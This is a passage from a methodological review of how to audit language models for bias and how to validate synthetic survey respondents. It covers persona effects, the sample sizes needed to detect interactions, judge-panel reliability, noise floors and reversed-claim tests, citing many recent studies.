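In the European study described earlier, Suchecki and Florès found that personas explain too much of the variation in synthetic answers, which they call over-determination. They estimated the typical human answer for each profile and compared it with the individual answers. The synthetic answers were closer to the typical answer than real people's answers were, with correlations of 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for real people.

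The models were much worse at matching the particular person behind each profile, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.26. Most of the shortfall from a perfect match comes from information the personas didn't include. The typical answer for a profile has a correlation of only 0.44 with an individual's answer, which is about the best anyone could do with the information in the profile. The models reached roughly 60% of that limit.

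Running the prompt again doesn't restore the missing variation. Answers from repeated runs of the same persona varied only 12% as much as real people's answers varied around the typical answer for their profile. The synthetic answers to the 15 questions also followed about five independent patterns, compared with nearly ten for the human answers.

The models relied heavily on a few persona details. Personal values accounted for about 70% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers and more than half of Gemini's, compared with about a third of humans'. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential detail from the personas, the next one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Removing the three most influential details cut the variation explained by the persona by about half.

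This reliance on values may explain why Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did not find exaggerated group differences. Their profiles listed facts such as role and education, which indicate less about a person's attitudes than a list of values does. Adding detail to a persona can therefore make each answer seem better justified but allow less of the disagreement found among real people.

### How the task changes what a test can find

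A model can also pass a bias test because the task leaves little room for bias to appear. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) gave models personas and compared three tasks. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the persona had a negligible and mostly random effect on scores. Signs of bias were stronger when the models graded a user's answer, and pronounced when they gave advice on salary negotiations.

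The correct answer to a knowledge question doesn't depend on the persona, but salary advice has no single correct answer, so the model has to use whatever it associates with the person. Knowledge tests can reveal persona bias, as they did for GPT-3.5 in *Bias Runs Deep*, but a good result on such a test is weak evidence of how a model will give advice.

The way texts are presented can affect a model's bias even when the model is asked for the same judgement. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally (2026) had models rate the writers of tweets on 12 traits. The tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African American English. The models showed more bias when they saw both versions together than when they saw each one separately. An auditor who submits one text at a time could therefore underestimate the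 bias of a system that ranks applicants against one another.

Passing an explicit bias test also doesn't rule out stereotyped associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Bai and colleagues, who found systematic stereotypes in models that had shown little bias on explicit tests. They used a word association test like the one in Feng and colleagues' study, described earlier. The score is

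score = (share of first word type matched to the stereotype) + (share of second word type matched to the stereotype) − 1

If a model assigns 90% of science words to men and 80% of arts words to women, its score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7.

Feng and colleagues found the same contrast within a single model. GPT-4o mini showed no gender or racial bias on multiple-choice questions, but its word associations almost always followed the stereotype. Neither result establishes how the model would treat a job applicant. The word-association test may exaggerate a weak association by forcing a choice. The multiple-choice test accepts "unknown" as an answer, so it may miss an association that affects less obvious decisions.

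### When a surface check is enough

Reading a sample of outputs is still a sensible first step. It can quickly reveal refusals, contradictions within a persona, or a model that treats the user's identity as its own, and any of these is a good reason to stop and fix the prompt. Finding none of them is only weak evidence that the outputs are unbiased, because all the problems described in this section can be present in answers that look right.

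Matching averages is enough when the average is all the user needs and someone has checked it against real answers from the same population. A newspaper that only wants the national level of support for a policy doesn't need every synthetic voter to have a realistic set of opinions. But the match may not last if the population changes. In the invented pipeline from the previous section, exaggerated differences between the parties left total support correct only while Democrats and Republicans were equal in number.

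Several of the studies include advice on suitable uses:

| Intended use | What has to be right | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software with varied personas | Overall totals, at most | Suitable, according to Bae |
| Finding the likely direction of a large effect | The direction | Suitable, according to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė |
| Comparing broad groups | The order of the groups | Suitable, according to Suchecki and Florès |
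| Estimating the share of women in an occupation | The combination of sex and occupation | Unsuitable, according to Bae |
| Predicting differences within a group | Individual answers | Unsuitable, according to Suchecki and Florès |

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's advice on direction and group comparisons needs some caution, because they base it mainly on differences between managers and other employees and on well-known relationships in research on work. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, described earlier, personas reversed the direction of a difference between groups slightly more often than they matched it. A researcher would need some real answers on the same subject before relying even on the direction.

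Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend using a statistical generator instead of a language model to plan the size of a study. The number of people needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the spread in their answers. On the job performance questions, the median model's answers had 0.55 times the spread of human answers. A researcher who planned a study from those answers would recruit about 30% of the people required (0.55² ≈ 0.30), even if the model's average answer to every question were correct.

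## How to design an audit that can detect interactions

Auditors usually need far more data to detect an interaction than a main effect. They also have to choose the right combinations to test, because an audit can't detect an interaction between two changes that never occur together in it, however much data it collects.

### Four designs for one small audit

In the invented hiring example from the first section, the auditor can change the wording, assign a persona and switch between two models, which gives eight combinations. In Model A, the gap between two applicant groups' interview rates was 2 points at baseline, 4 with the new wording, 5 with the persona and 12 with both. In Model B, the corresponding gaps were 2, 4, 5 and 3. Suppose each combination takes 1,000 model calls, 500 for each group, and ignore random error for now.

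| Design | Combinations | Model calls | Average gap found | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt (baseline, Model A) | 1 | 1,000 | 2 | The gap for that combination |
| One factor at a time | 4 | 4,000 | 3.25 | The effect of each change from the baseline |
| Every combination | 8 | 8,000 | 4.6 | All main effects and interactions |
| Random sample of combinations | 4 | 4,000 | 2.75 to 6.5, depending on the draw | The overall average, roughly |

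Changing one factor at a time shows that the wording adds 2 points, the persona adds 3 and the model makes no difference, but it misses the interactions between wording and persona, which have opposite signs in the two models.

The random sample isn't weighted toward the baseline, so its average is correct over many draws. But any one draw has only a 50% chance of including the combination with the 12-point gap. Four results are also too few to estimate separately the eight quantities that describe the full set: the overall average, three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction.

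Testing every combination gives a more precise estimate from the same number of calls. With 8,000 calls, the full design estimates the effect of the wording by comparing 4,000 answers with 4,000 others. If the one-factor design splits them equally among its four combinations, it compares only 2,000 with 2,000. It would need 16,000 calls to match the full design's precision.

The full design becomes impractical as the number of factors and settings grows. Five factors with four settings each make 1,024 combinations, while changing one factor at a time requires only 16. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements about politics. They varied the language, instructions, answer symbols, option order and persona wording, among other things, which gave them 134,400 combinations to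 choose from.

For each version of a model and each political persona, Debevc and colleagues drew 300 combinations by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over the settings of every factor. Each of the 14 languages appeared about 21 times and each of the five instructions about 60 times, which was enough to estimate main effects. But each pairing of a language and an instruction appeared only about four times, and they acknowledge that the design can't identify every interaction.

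They also balanced the order of the answer options. With the standard order, a model that always chose the first option, regardless of the statement, would score 4.36 on a social scale from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). Averaging over four arrangements of the options and answer symbols brings that score to zero.

### How much data an interaction needs

Suppose an audit has factors with two settings each and divides N independent answers equally among the combinations of settings. Let σ be the standard deviation of answers within each combination. The average of n answers then has a variance of σ²/n, and the variance of a sum or difference of separate averages is the sum of their variances.

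- **Main effect:** The contrast compares two averages of N/2 answers. Its variance is 2 × σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N, so its standard error is 2σ/√N.
- **Two-way interaction:** The contrast combines four averages of N/4 answers. Its variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N, so its standard error is 4σ/√N.
- **Three-way interaction:** The contrast combines eight averages of N/8 answers. Its variance is 8 × σ²/(N/8) = 64σ²/N, so its standard error is 8σ/√N.

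Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting a two-way interaction takes 4 times as much data as detecting a main effect of the same size, and detecting a three-way interaction takes 16 times as much.

Interactions are often smaller than main effects, which makes them even harder to detect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, considers an interaction half the size of a main effect. The interaction's estimate has twice the standard error, so detecting it as reliably as the main effect takes 16 times as much data. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting that interaction.

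These ratios depend on how a paper defines an interaction. Under Yates's convention, described earlier, all three standard errors are 2σ/√N. *is the power to test an interaction effect* (2019) points out that a main effect and an interaction of equal magnitude are then equally easy to detect. But the convention also gives the same interaction a smaller value, so detecting it still takes the same amount of data.

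To plan an audit, the auditor needs a value for σ. For yes-or-no recommendations with a rate near 50%, it is about 50 percentage points. A common goal is an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. The number of answers is then

N = (2.8 × kσ / effect)²

where k is 2 for a main effect, 4 for a two-way interaction and 8 for a three-way interaction. For a main effect of 7 points, the formula gives 1,600 answers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), an audit of chatbots, reports almost the same figure from standard software: 796 answers per condition to distinguish 50% from 57%.

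Detecting Model A's interaction of 5 points would take about 50,000 answers. It counts as a three-way interaction here because the gap is itself a difference between two groups. With the 4,000 calls assumed above for Model A, the standard error would be 6.3 points, larger than the interaction.

Sending the same applications through every combination can reduce the number of answers needed. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend a similar approach, keeping the underlying request identical word for word. If any two answers about the same application have a correlation of 0.9, the contrast has a tenth of the variance, and about 5,000 answers are enough. But the audit still needs many different applications. Sending 50 applications 100 times each gives a precise result for those 50 but little information about others.

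The amount of data needed also depends on the shape of the interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 types. The table gives four simple cases, in which a second change alters the effect of the first.

| What the second change does to the first effect | Size of the interaction relative to that effect | Total data, compared with testing the first effect alone |
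|---|---|---|
| Reverses it completely | 2 | The same |
| Removes it | 1 | 4 times |
| Reduces it by 70% | 0.7 | About 8 times |
| Halves it | 0.5 | 16 times |

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates that if a study with two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, adding a second factor while keeping the same number of people in each condition gives a 51% chance of detecting that the second factor removes the effect. An audit of this size could probably detect a reversal but would often miss a bias that the second factor only weakens.

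### Spreading a fixed budget over more prompts

*BiAxisBias* shows how much the choice of prompts matters when the number of model calls is fixed. It tested eight models on 200 statements expressing stereotypes, each used with 401 prompt templates, for a total of 641,600 responses. The templates varied the task, the perspective (for example, attributing a belief to the media), the role assigned to the model and the emotional tone. The bias score was the percentage of answers that followed the stereotype.

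A separate test used five equivalent questions, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs. Some of these changes were random, because identical calls at temperature zero sometimes gave different answers. In the matched comparison described earlier, answers changed about 4 percentage points more often when the question was reworded than when it was repeated. That difference is distinguishable from zero for these eight models, but not when the analysis treats them as a sample of models in general.

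Changing the wording shifted a model's score by anywhere from 5 points (GPT-OSS 20B) to 14 points (LLaMA-3 70B), but mostly left the models' ranking unchanged. Changing the task format affected the ranking more. The researchers turned the same 200 statements into four kinds of task, three of them modelled on existing bias benchmarks, and 9 of the 28 model pairs changed order at least once. GPT-5.4 scored 6.75 points lower than LLaMA-3 70B on contextual questions but 24 points higher when asked to choose the more natural of two sentences. Some of the other reversals were near ties, and only five of the nine were statistically clear in both directions.

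The researchers then tested how well an audit with 200 responses per model could reproduce the average over 360 of the templates, which covered 18 conditions. They simulated 10,000 audits of each kind by drawing from their existing responses.

| Spread of the 200 responses | Average error (points) | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| 4 conditions | 6.28 | 12.1% |
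| 9 conditions | 3.80 | 8.1% |
| All 18 conditions, with a fixed share for each (stratified) | 1.75 | 5.5% |
| Random sample of all templates and statements | 1.86 | 4.8% |

The models' scores on the full set ranged from 3.6% to 26.2%, so the error with one template was nearly half the gap between the least and most biased models. Stratified sampling was little better than random sampling. An auditor can therefore get most of the benefit by using a different prompt for almost every response.

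An audit that only rewords one question can miss differences that appear when the conditions vary. GPT-OSS 20B had the lowest bias score of the eight models with all five equivalent wordings, but the highest average score across 18 conditions.

These error figures measure how closely a small audit matches a larger one built from the same prompts. They don't measure how accurately either audit estimates bias in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the conditions to cover a wide range and weighted them equally.

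The researchers also couldn't identify interactions from the main set of templates, so they used the separate grid described in the first section, which had 33,545 valid responses. The task accounted for 8.7% of the variation, the tone for 1.0%, and the interaction between them for 4.7%. The effect of tone therefore depended heavily on the task. An auditor who varied the tone within a single task would have missed this. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and the interaction's share ranged from 1.9% to 11.3% across models.

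### Errors that more answers cannot reduce

Using one template produces a large error because that template's quirks affect every answer. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for psychological tests in 1972, provides a way to calculate such errors. It treats a study's questions, prompts and judges as samples from all those the researcher could have used. A pilot study estimates how much results vary with each of them, and a "decision study" then uses those estimates to predict how precise other designs would be.

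Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the theory to language models. With N items, V prompts, M judge models and R repeated calls, a simplified version of the formula for the variance of the average score is

Var = σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item × prompt)/(NV) + σ²(item × judge)/(NM) + σ²(prompt × judge)/(VM) + σ²(repeat)/(NVMR)

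Adding items reduces every term that has N in the denominator. It does not reduce the terms for differences between prompts, differences between judges, or the interaction between prompt and judge, which shrink only if the audit uses more prompts or judges. Repeating calls reduces only the last term.

For example, suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 30 points between items, 4 between prompts and 3 between judges, and ignore the other terms.

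| Invented data | Judged answers | Standard error from items only | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 prompt, 1 judge | 100 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 items, 1 prompt, 1 judge | 10,000 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| 100 items, 5 prompts, 3 judges | 1,500 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

In the second row, the auditor would report a very precise result that could easily be off by several points. The third design is more accurate and uses less than a sixth as many judged answers. The sample-size formulas above also give the precision for the settings tested, not for other wordings or models.

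Messing found this problem in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons, an interval based on one judge model and one prompt contained the average over three judges and five prompts only 78% of the time. With 100 comparisons, it contained the average more often, because the interval was wide enough to include the error from the choice of judge and prompt.

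The best way to spend a larger budget depends on the task. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between judges and the judges' interactions with items and prompts accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score, while prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each halved the standard error at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as the original one-prompt, one-judge design and reduced the error by only another 5%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test that needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so adding questions helped most.

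A panel of three judges gives only a rough estimate of how much judges differ in general. Messing also leaves out interactions between the judge and the model that wrote the answer. These could matter in a bias audit that compares models, for example if a judge rated its own answers leniently. The pilot for a bias audit should analyze the gap between groups rather than the average score, because a prompt that raises both groups' scores equally adds to the variance of the average but leaves the gap unchanged.

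### Specification curves and favourable configurations

If results vary between equally defensible configurations, an auditor or a company can try several and report the best one. Messing gives a formula for how much this improves a score on average:

expected gain = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ(pipeline)

Here K is the number of configurations tried, the Zs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ(pipeline) is the standard deviation between configurations. For K = 27, the expected maximum is about 2. If a bias score has a standard deviation of 3 points between configurations, someone who tries 27 and reports the best score can expect it to be about 6 points better than the average. Messing chose 27 because Singh and colleagues had documented 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch.

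A specification curve makes this kind of selection visible. The researcher lists the defensible combinations of choices, runs the analysis with each and plots all the results from lowest to highest, showing the choices that produced each result below it. "Multiverse analysis" is a broader term for testing a conclusion across all the defensible choices.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) used specification curves to study silicon samples, sets of synthetic respondents that stand in for human ones. The human data came from 85 people who had completed a scale measuring belief in a just world and another comparing their gut feelings about African Americans and European Americans. Cummins simulated these people with 252 configurations, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic details in the prompt and the way the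 questions were grouped.

The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 among the human respondents and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. The most accurate configuration used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24, but lowering the temperature to 0.5 gave 0.00 and raising it to 1.5 gave −0.18. Chance could explain some of these differences, because a correlation based on 85 respondents has a standard error of about 0.11, but it can't plausibly explain the full range.

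No single configuration was best for every purpose, because those that did well on one criterion often did poorly on another. Configurations that ranked people more accurately on the just-world scale tended to have larger errors in the correlation between the two scales. Configurations that reproduced the distribution of answers well on one scale were not reliably better on the other.

The human benchmark was also uncertain. Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into two halves and used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulations, so the typical configuration did almost as well as a small human sample. But at least one configuration beat the human prediction in 99.7% of the splits, so a researcher who tried them all could nearly always find one that looked better than real data.

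The journal version, published in 2026, reanalyzes a well-known 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues. They reported that GPT-3 could reproduce how American voters' answers were associated with one another, with a correlation of 0.72 between the simulated and human patterns. Cummins repeated the task with 500 of the voters and 66 configurations, 53 of which produced enough usable answers. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Some configurations had very few complete respondents, but the range was still 0.23 to 0.78 among configurations with at least 100.

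Cummins then tested whether a researcher could safely choose the best configuration using half of the human data. With the 85 people in the first study, the chosen configuration missed the correlation by only 0.003 in that half but by 0.381 in the other. With the 500 voters, the choice held up much better, and the match between the patterns fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Cummins thinks the larger sample is a likely reason, but doesn't rule out others, such as a mismatch between the criterion used to choose the configuration and the broader task.

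A specification curve alone shows how much results vary, but not which choices interact. Detecting interactions also requires configurations that include balanced combinations of those choices.

### An audit procedure

These findings suggest the following procedure.

1. **Define the claim.** The auditor decides what counts as bias, which scale to use, how large an effect would matter and which users and requests the result should represent. Cummins recommends registering the purpose, the human benchmark and the criterion for success in advance, so that no one can choose them after seeing the results.

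2. **Choose the settings before testing.** Wordings meant to be equivalent have to ask for the same thing. One of Messing's five MMLU prompts omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and the system cut off many of the replies. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance related to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. For identity cues, Abeliuk and colleagues recommend language that people actually use, because extreme examples can distort the bias found in practice.

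3. **Run a small pilot with repeated calls.** The pilot tests every combination of a few settings, with several identical calls for each, to separate interactions from random variation. It should also check whether the model responds to the persona at all. Rahul and colleagues required this of every model they audited, since a model whose answers barely change with the persona can't show bias.

4. **Combine the important factors fully and sample the rest.** For a hiring assistant, the auditor might test every combination of applicant group, assigned persona and model, while drawing the applications and wordings at random and balancing the order of the options. The same applications and wordings should appear in every combination. The pilot's variances and the formulas above then give the number of calls. If that number is unaffordable, the auditor can test fewer interactions or accept that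 only large ones will be detectable.

5. **Correct for the number of tests.** Rahul and colleagues tested 738 pairs of identities. At the usual 5% level, about 37 would appear significant by chance even if none of them interacted. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but each test then needs about three times as much data to keep an 80% chance of detecting an effect. A short list of interactions chosen in advance is much cheaper. It also helps to set a minimum group size and to check whether rounding could have created an interaction. In Rahul and colleagues' artificial data, rounding alone created detectable interactions in about three of the 738 groups.

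6. **Confirm the findings on new data.** The auditor repeats the significant tests with applications and wordings that played no part in finding them. The strongest interactions in the audit of Indian personas passed such a test in nearly every model that Rahul and colleagues retested.

7. **Report every combination tested.** The report should include the full specification curve, the size of each effect with its uncertainty, and the number of refusals and unusable answers. *BiAxisBias* counts an answer without a clear choice as missing rather than as unbiased, because a model could otherwise improve its score by failing to answer. The report should also list the interactions that the design could not estimate, so that readers don't mistake them for interactions that the audit looked for and did not find.

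## Checking a bias finding with several independent measures

Repeating an audit on new applications and wordings can show that a result was not a fluke, but it can't reveal an error in the measure itself. Suppose an auditor signals race through applicants' names, and the names chosen for Black applicants also suggest a working-class background. If the model is biased against working-class applicants, the result will look like racial bias in the original audit and in every repetition that uses the same names.

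Triangulation means testing one claim with several measures whose errors have different causes. Here the auditor could repeat the test with race stated explicitly. This may make the model respond more cautiously, but it doesn't suggest a social class, as names can. If both cues produce the same gap, neither caution nor class easily explains it. Ten lists of names would be much weaker evidence, because all ten could carry the same class signal.

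### When agreement counts as evidence

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. For example, if a model recommends fewer interviews for women and also suggests lower starting salaries for equally qualified women, the two tasks indicate the same bias.

A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't respond to things it isn't meant to measure. For example, a test of bias against African American English should find almost no difference between two Standard English sentences when only one contains swearing. If it finds a large difference, it may be measuring a reaction to informal language rather than to dialect. One sentence pair in the dialect study by Ullasci and colleagues carries this risk.

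How much several measures add to one depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose there are k measures, each with an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

Var(average) = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/k. So k correlated measures give the same variance as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Seven measures with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never bring the equivalent above 1/ρ = 2.

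Averaging several measures never removes an error they all share. If every measure overstates a gap by 3 points, so does their average. Correlations between the measures won't reveal the error either, because a constant error doesn't make their results vary.

### Panels of model judges

Some audits use a panel of judge models to reduce the influence of any one judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on about 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. About half of the errors on those items came from a shared tendency to choose the label "contradiction" too often.

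*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes another panel, in which ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the judges' shared errors, so a varied panel does not guarantee independent judgements.

Those two studies could identify errors because they had reference answers. Bias ratings usually have no reference answers, so an auditor can see only how well the judges agree. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) studied this kind of agreement outside bias research. Seven models from seven companies scored transcripts of 1,946 calls in which managers of large American firms answered analysts' questions. The models scored 13 measures, such as sentiment, integrity and political risk, using the same texts, definitions and scales.

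The average rank correlation between two models was only 0.52. Of the variation in scores, 34.4% came from the models agreeing that some texts should score higher than others, 33.4% from some models consistently giving higher scores than others, and 32.2% from models reacting differently to particular texts, together with random variation. Not all of the 34.4% is accurate measurement, because any error shared by the seven models counts as agreement.

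The sentiment scores show that models can agree with one another but lack convergent validity, which is agreement with a different kind of measure of the same thing. The seven models agreed more on sentiment than on any other measure, with an average correlation of 0.85. But their average score had a correlation of only 0.29 with an established measure that counts positive and negative words. Word counts can also misjudge sentiment, so this result can't show which method is wrong.

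On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average of seven models' scores had a reliability of 0.84 for ranking texts and 0.72 for the level of the scores. A panel of bias judges is therefore better at finding the more biased of two answers than at deciding whether an answer deserves more than 3 out of 10. If the same judges rate the answers about both groups, their leniency distorts the gap between the groups' scores only when they are more lenient towards one group. Both reliability figures assume that the models' errors are independent, so they are too high if the models share errors.

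Keeping only confident ratings doesn't improve agreement between models. When both models in a pair reported confidence at or above their own median, the average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48. Newer models agree more closely. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 calls with two models from September 2026, and the correlation between the OpenAI and Google models rose from 0.68 to 0.73 for how clearly managers answered. For the number of specific details divided by total words, it rose from 0.37 to 0.61, which is still low for a task with an explicit rule.

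### How large a difference can noise produce?

Before explaining why two bias scores differ, an auditor needs to know the noise floor, which is how much the scores would differ if nothing relevant had changed.

Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, measured it for comparisons between languages. Each of 362 English items had a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation, and a machine translated them into seven other languages. The score for an item was

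S = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the average log-probabilities per token that a model gave to the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped continuations. A score of 0.5 means no preference. Ten open models averaged 0.536 in English, and every model's score was lower in every other language. That makes 70 results in the same direction, but they are far from 70 independent confirmations, because all the models read the same translations.

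To find the noise floor, Kumar translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back into English, then scored them again. The average typically moved by 0.008. Some movement is inevitable with a limited number of items. If individual scores change at random with a standard deviation of σ, the average over n items will move by about σ√(2/(πn)), which is 0.008 for σ = 0.20 and 360 items.

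The drop in Spanish was 0.007, no larger than the floor. The drops in Korean, Swahili and Hindi were between 0.026 and 0.030, and they clearly exceeded the effect of rewording in a test that compared each translated item with its own English original.

Kumar also added artificial shifts of known size to check what the test could detect. For a single model, the test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. If the test finds no drop in one model, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has no drop.

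Even a real drop doesn't show that a model is less biased in the other language. In most of the other languages, the models' preferences were about as far from neutral as in English, but they had shifted to different items and partly cancelled out in the average. An item's English score had a correlation of 0.48 with its score after rewording, but only 0.23 with its score after translation. The scores weren't simply unreliable, at least in Hindi, where the correlation between an item's scores before and after rewording was 0.84.

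A shared error can also come from the auditor's own software. When Kumar deliberately reintroduced two common labelling mistakes, one of which reads the benchmark's labels backwards, English appeared slightly anti-stereotypical and none of the drops was reliable. Testing more models would not have exposed the mistakes, because every model's results went through the same code.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared noise with the differences between models. Twelve models answered ten survey questions that researchers use to place countries on a cultural map. For each model and question, the study calculated

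noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten repeated runs, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation over 30 prompts that varied the tone and the description of the respondent. The signal, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. If a model's answers vary by 0.5 points between runs and 0.7 between prompts, and the models' averages vary by 1 point, the ratio is 1.2.

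The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 valid model-question pairs. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries.

These figures describe the reliability of a single answer. An average over many prompts would be more precise, so a ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the models can't be told apart. The formula also counts only differences between models as signal, so it can't detect a bias that all of them share. All ten models that could be placed on the map were in its "self-expressive" half, which fits earlier findings that models lean towards Western values. The general lean therefore looks much more reliable than any one model's position. But every prompt was in English, and Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that other languages might give a different result. They also stress that their ratio tests only whether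 answers are consistent, not whether they measure culture.

Kumar's noise floor is easier to apply to a bias gap because both come from the same items and scoring.

### Reversing the claim

Reversed framing tests a claim and its opposite to cancel out a model's general tendency to disagree, which is easier than estimating that tendency. A model with this tendency will reject the claim that men make better managers, and an auditor might mistake this for a preference for women. If the auditor also tests the claim that women make better managers, a general tendency to disagree should lower agreement with both claims, while a real preference should produce different answers to them.

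In *BiasLab* (2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues used this method on ten models, six workplace topics and 12 languages. With 30 repetitions of each claim, this gave 43,200 responses. They scored each answer from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), changed the sign for reversed claims, and averaged:

preference = (agreement with claim − agreement with reversed claim) / 2

The same two numbers also measure the general tendency to agree:

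tendency = (agreement with claim + agreement with reversed claim) / 2

| Model | Claim: which is better? | Agreement with claim | Agreement with reversed claim | Preference | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Male over female managers | −2.00 | −0.98 | −0.51 | −1.49 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | Hiring younger over older workers | −0.88 | −1.02 | +0.07 | −0.95 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Hiring younger over older workers | −0.94 | +0.59 | −0.77 | −0.18 |
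| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Five-day over four-day week | +0.51 | +1.10 | −0.29 | +0.81 |

GPT-5.2 disagreed that men are more effective managers and also, less strongly, that women are. Judged on the first claim alone, it would seem to have the strongest possible preference for female managers, but most of that score comes from rejecting both claims. LLaMA 4 clearly preferred older workers, but it agreed both that a five-day week is better and that a four-day week is better.

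Guey and colleagues' tables list the scores for reversed claims with the sign already changed, so the +0.98 for GPT-5.2 means that it disagreed with the claim that women are more effective. No other reading gives the overall score of −0.51. Guey and colleagues nevertheless describe the models as partly endorsing that claim. They also report that LLaMA 4 rejected both claims about age, but when the signs are read correctly, it was the only model that on average agreed with the claim favouring older workers.

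In the variance formula, a general tendency to disagree is an error with a correlation of −1 between the two signed scores, so two measures are enough to remove it. Reversing the claim can't remove an error that affects only one version. If training has made models especially unlikely to agree that men are superior, the result will still look like a preference for women, though this training may not affect how the models rate actual candidates.

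### Which human data to compare

When bias means a departure from a human reference, the most useful independent measure is data from people, because a language model's errors don't affect it. The right data depend on the claim. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, distinguish several levels of match between simulated and real people. Applied to the economist from the first section, who wants to simulate employers, they look like this:

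| What the economist wants to know | Human data to compare |
|---|---|
| How employers rate an applicant on average | Average ratings from real employers |
| How much employers disagree | The spread of those ratings |
| Which employers favour which applicants | Differences and correlations in real ratings |
| Whether removing names from applications would help | The effect in an experiment with real employers |
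| Whom employers would invite to an interview | Records of real invitations |

The last row matters because people don't always do what they say. A simulation could match employers' survey answers perfectly and still miss discrimination they don't admit to. Kutzner and colleagues also count too much consistency as a failure. In one earlier study with human participants, the correlation between general and domain-specific life satisfaction was 0.32 with one order of questions and 0.67 with the other. A simulated respondent whose answers didn't depend on the order would fail to reproduce this feature of human answers.

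A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) had four models answer a European survey about AI using the profiles of thousands of its respondents. On general attitudes, scored from 1 to 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to individual respondents' answers, with a typical error of 0.54 points, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4.1 mini. But Claude's answers had only 54% of the spread of the respondents' answers, while GPT-4.1 mini's had 85%. On questions about specific uses of AI at work, such as monitoring staff, all four models' answers were too negative, by 0.26 to 0.69 points.

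A model may match people's answers on one task but not match the same people's answers on another. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) analysed data in which GPT-4.1 mini imitated about 2,000 real Americans. The correlation between real and simulated answers was 0.86 for grocery-buying decisions but only about 0.39 for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it. The model reasoned more logically than the people it imitated.

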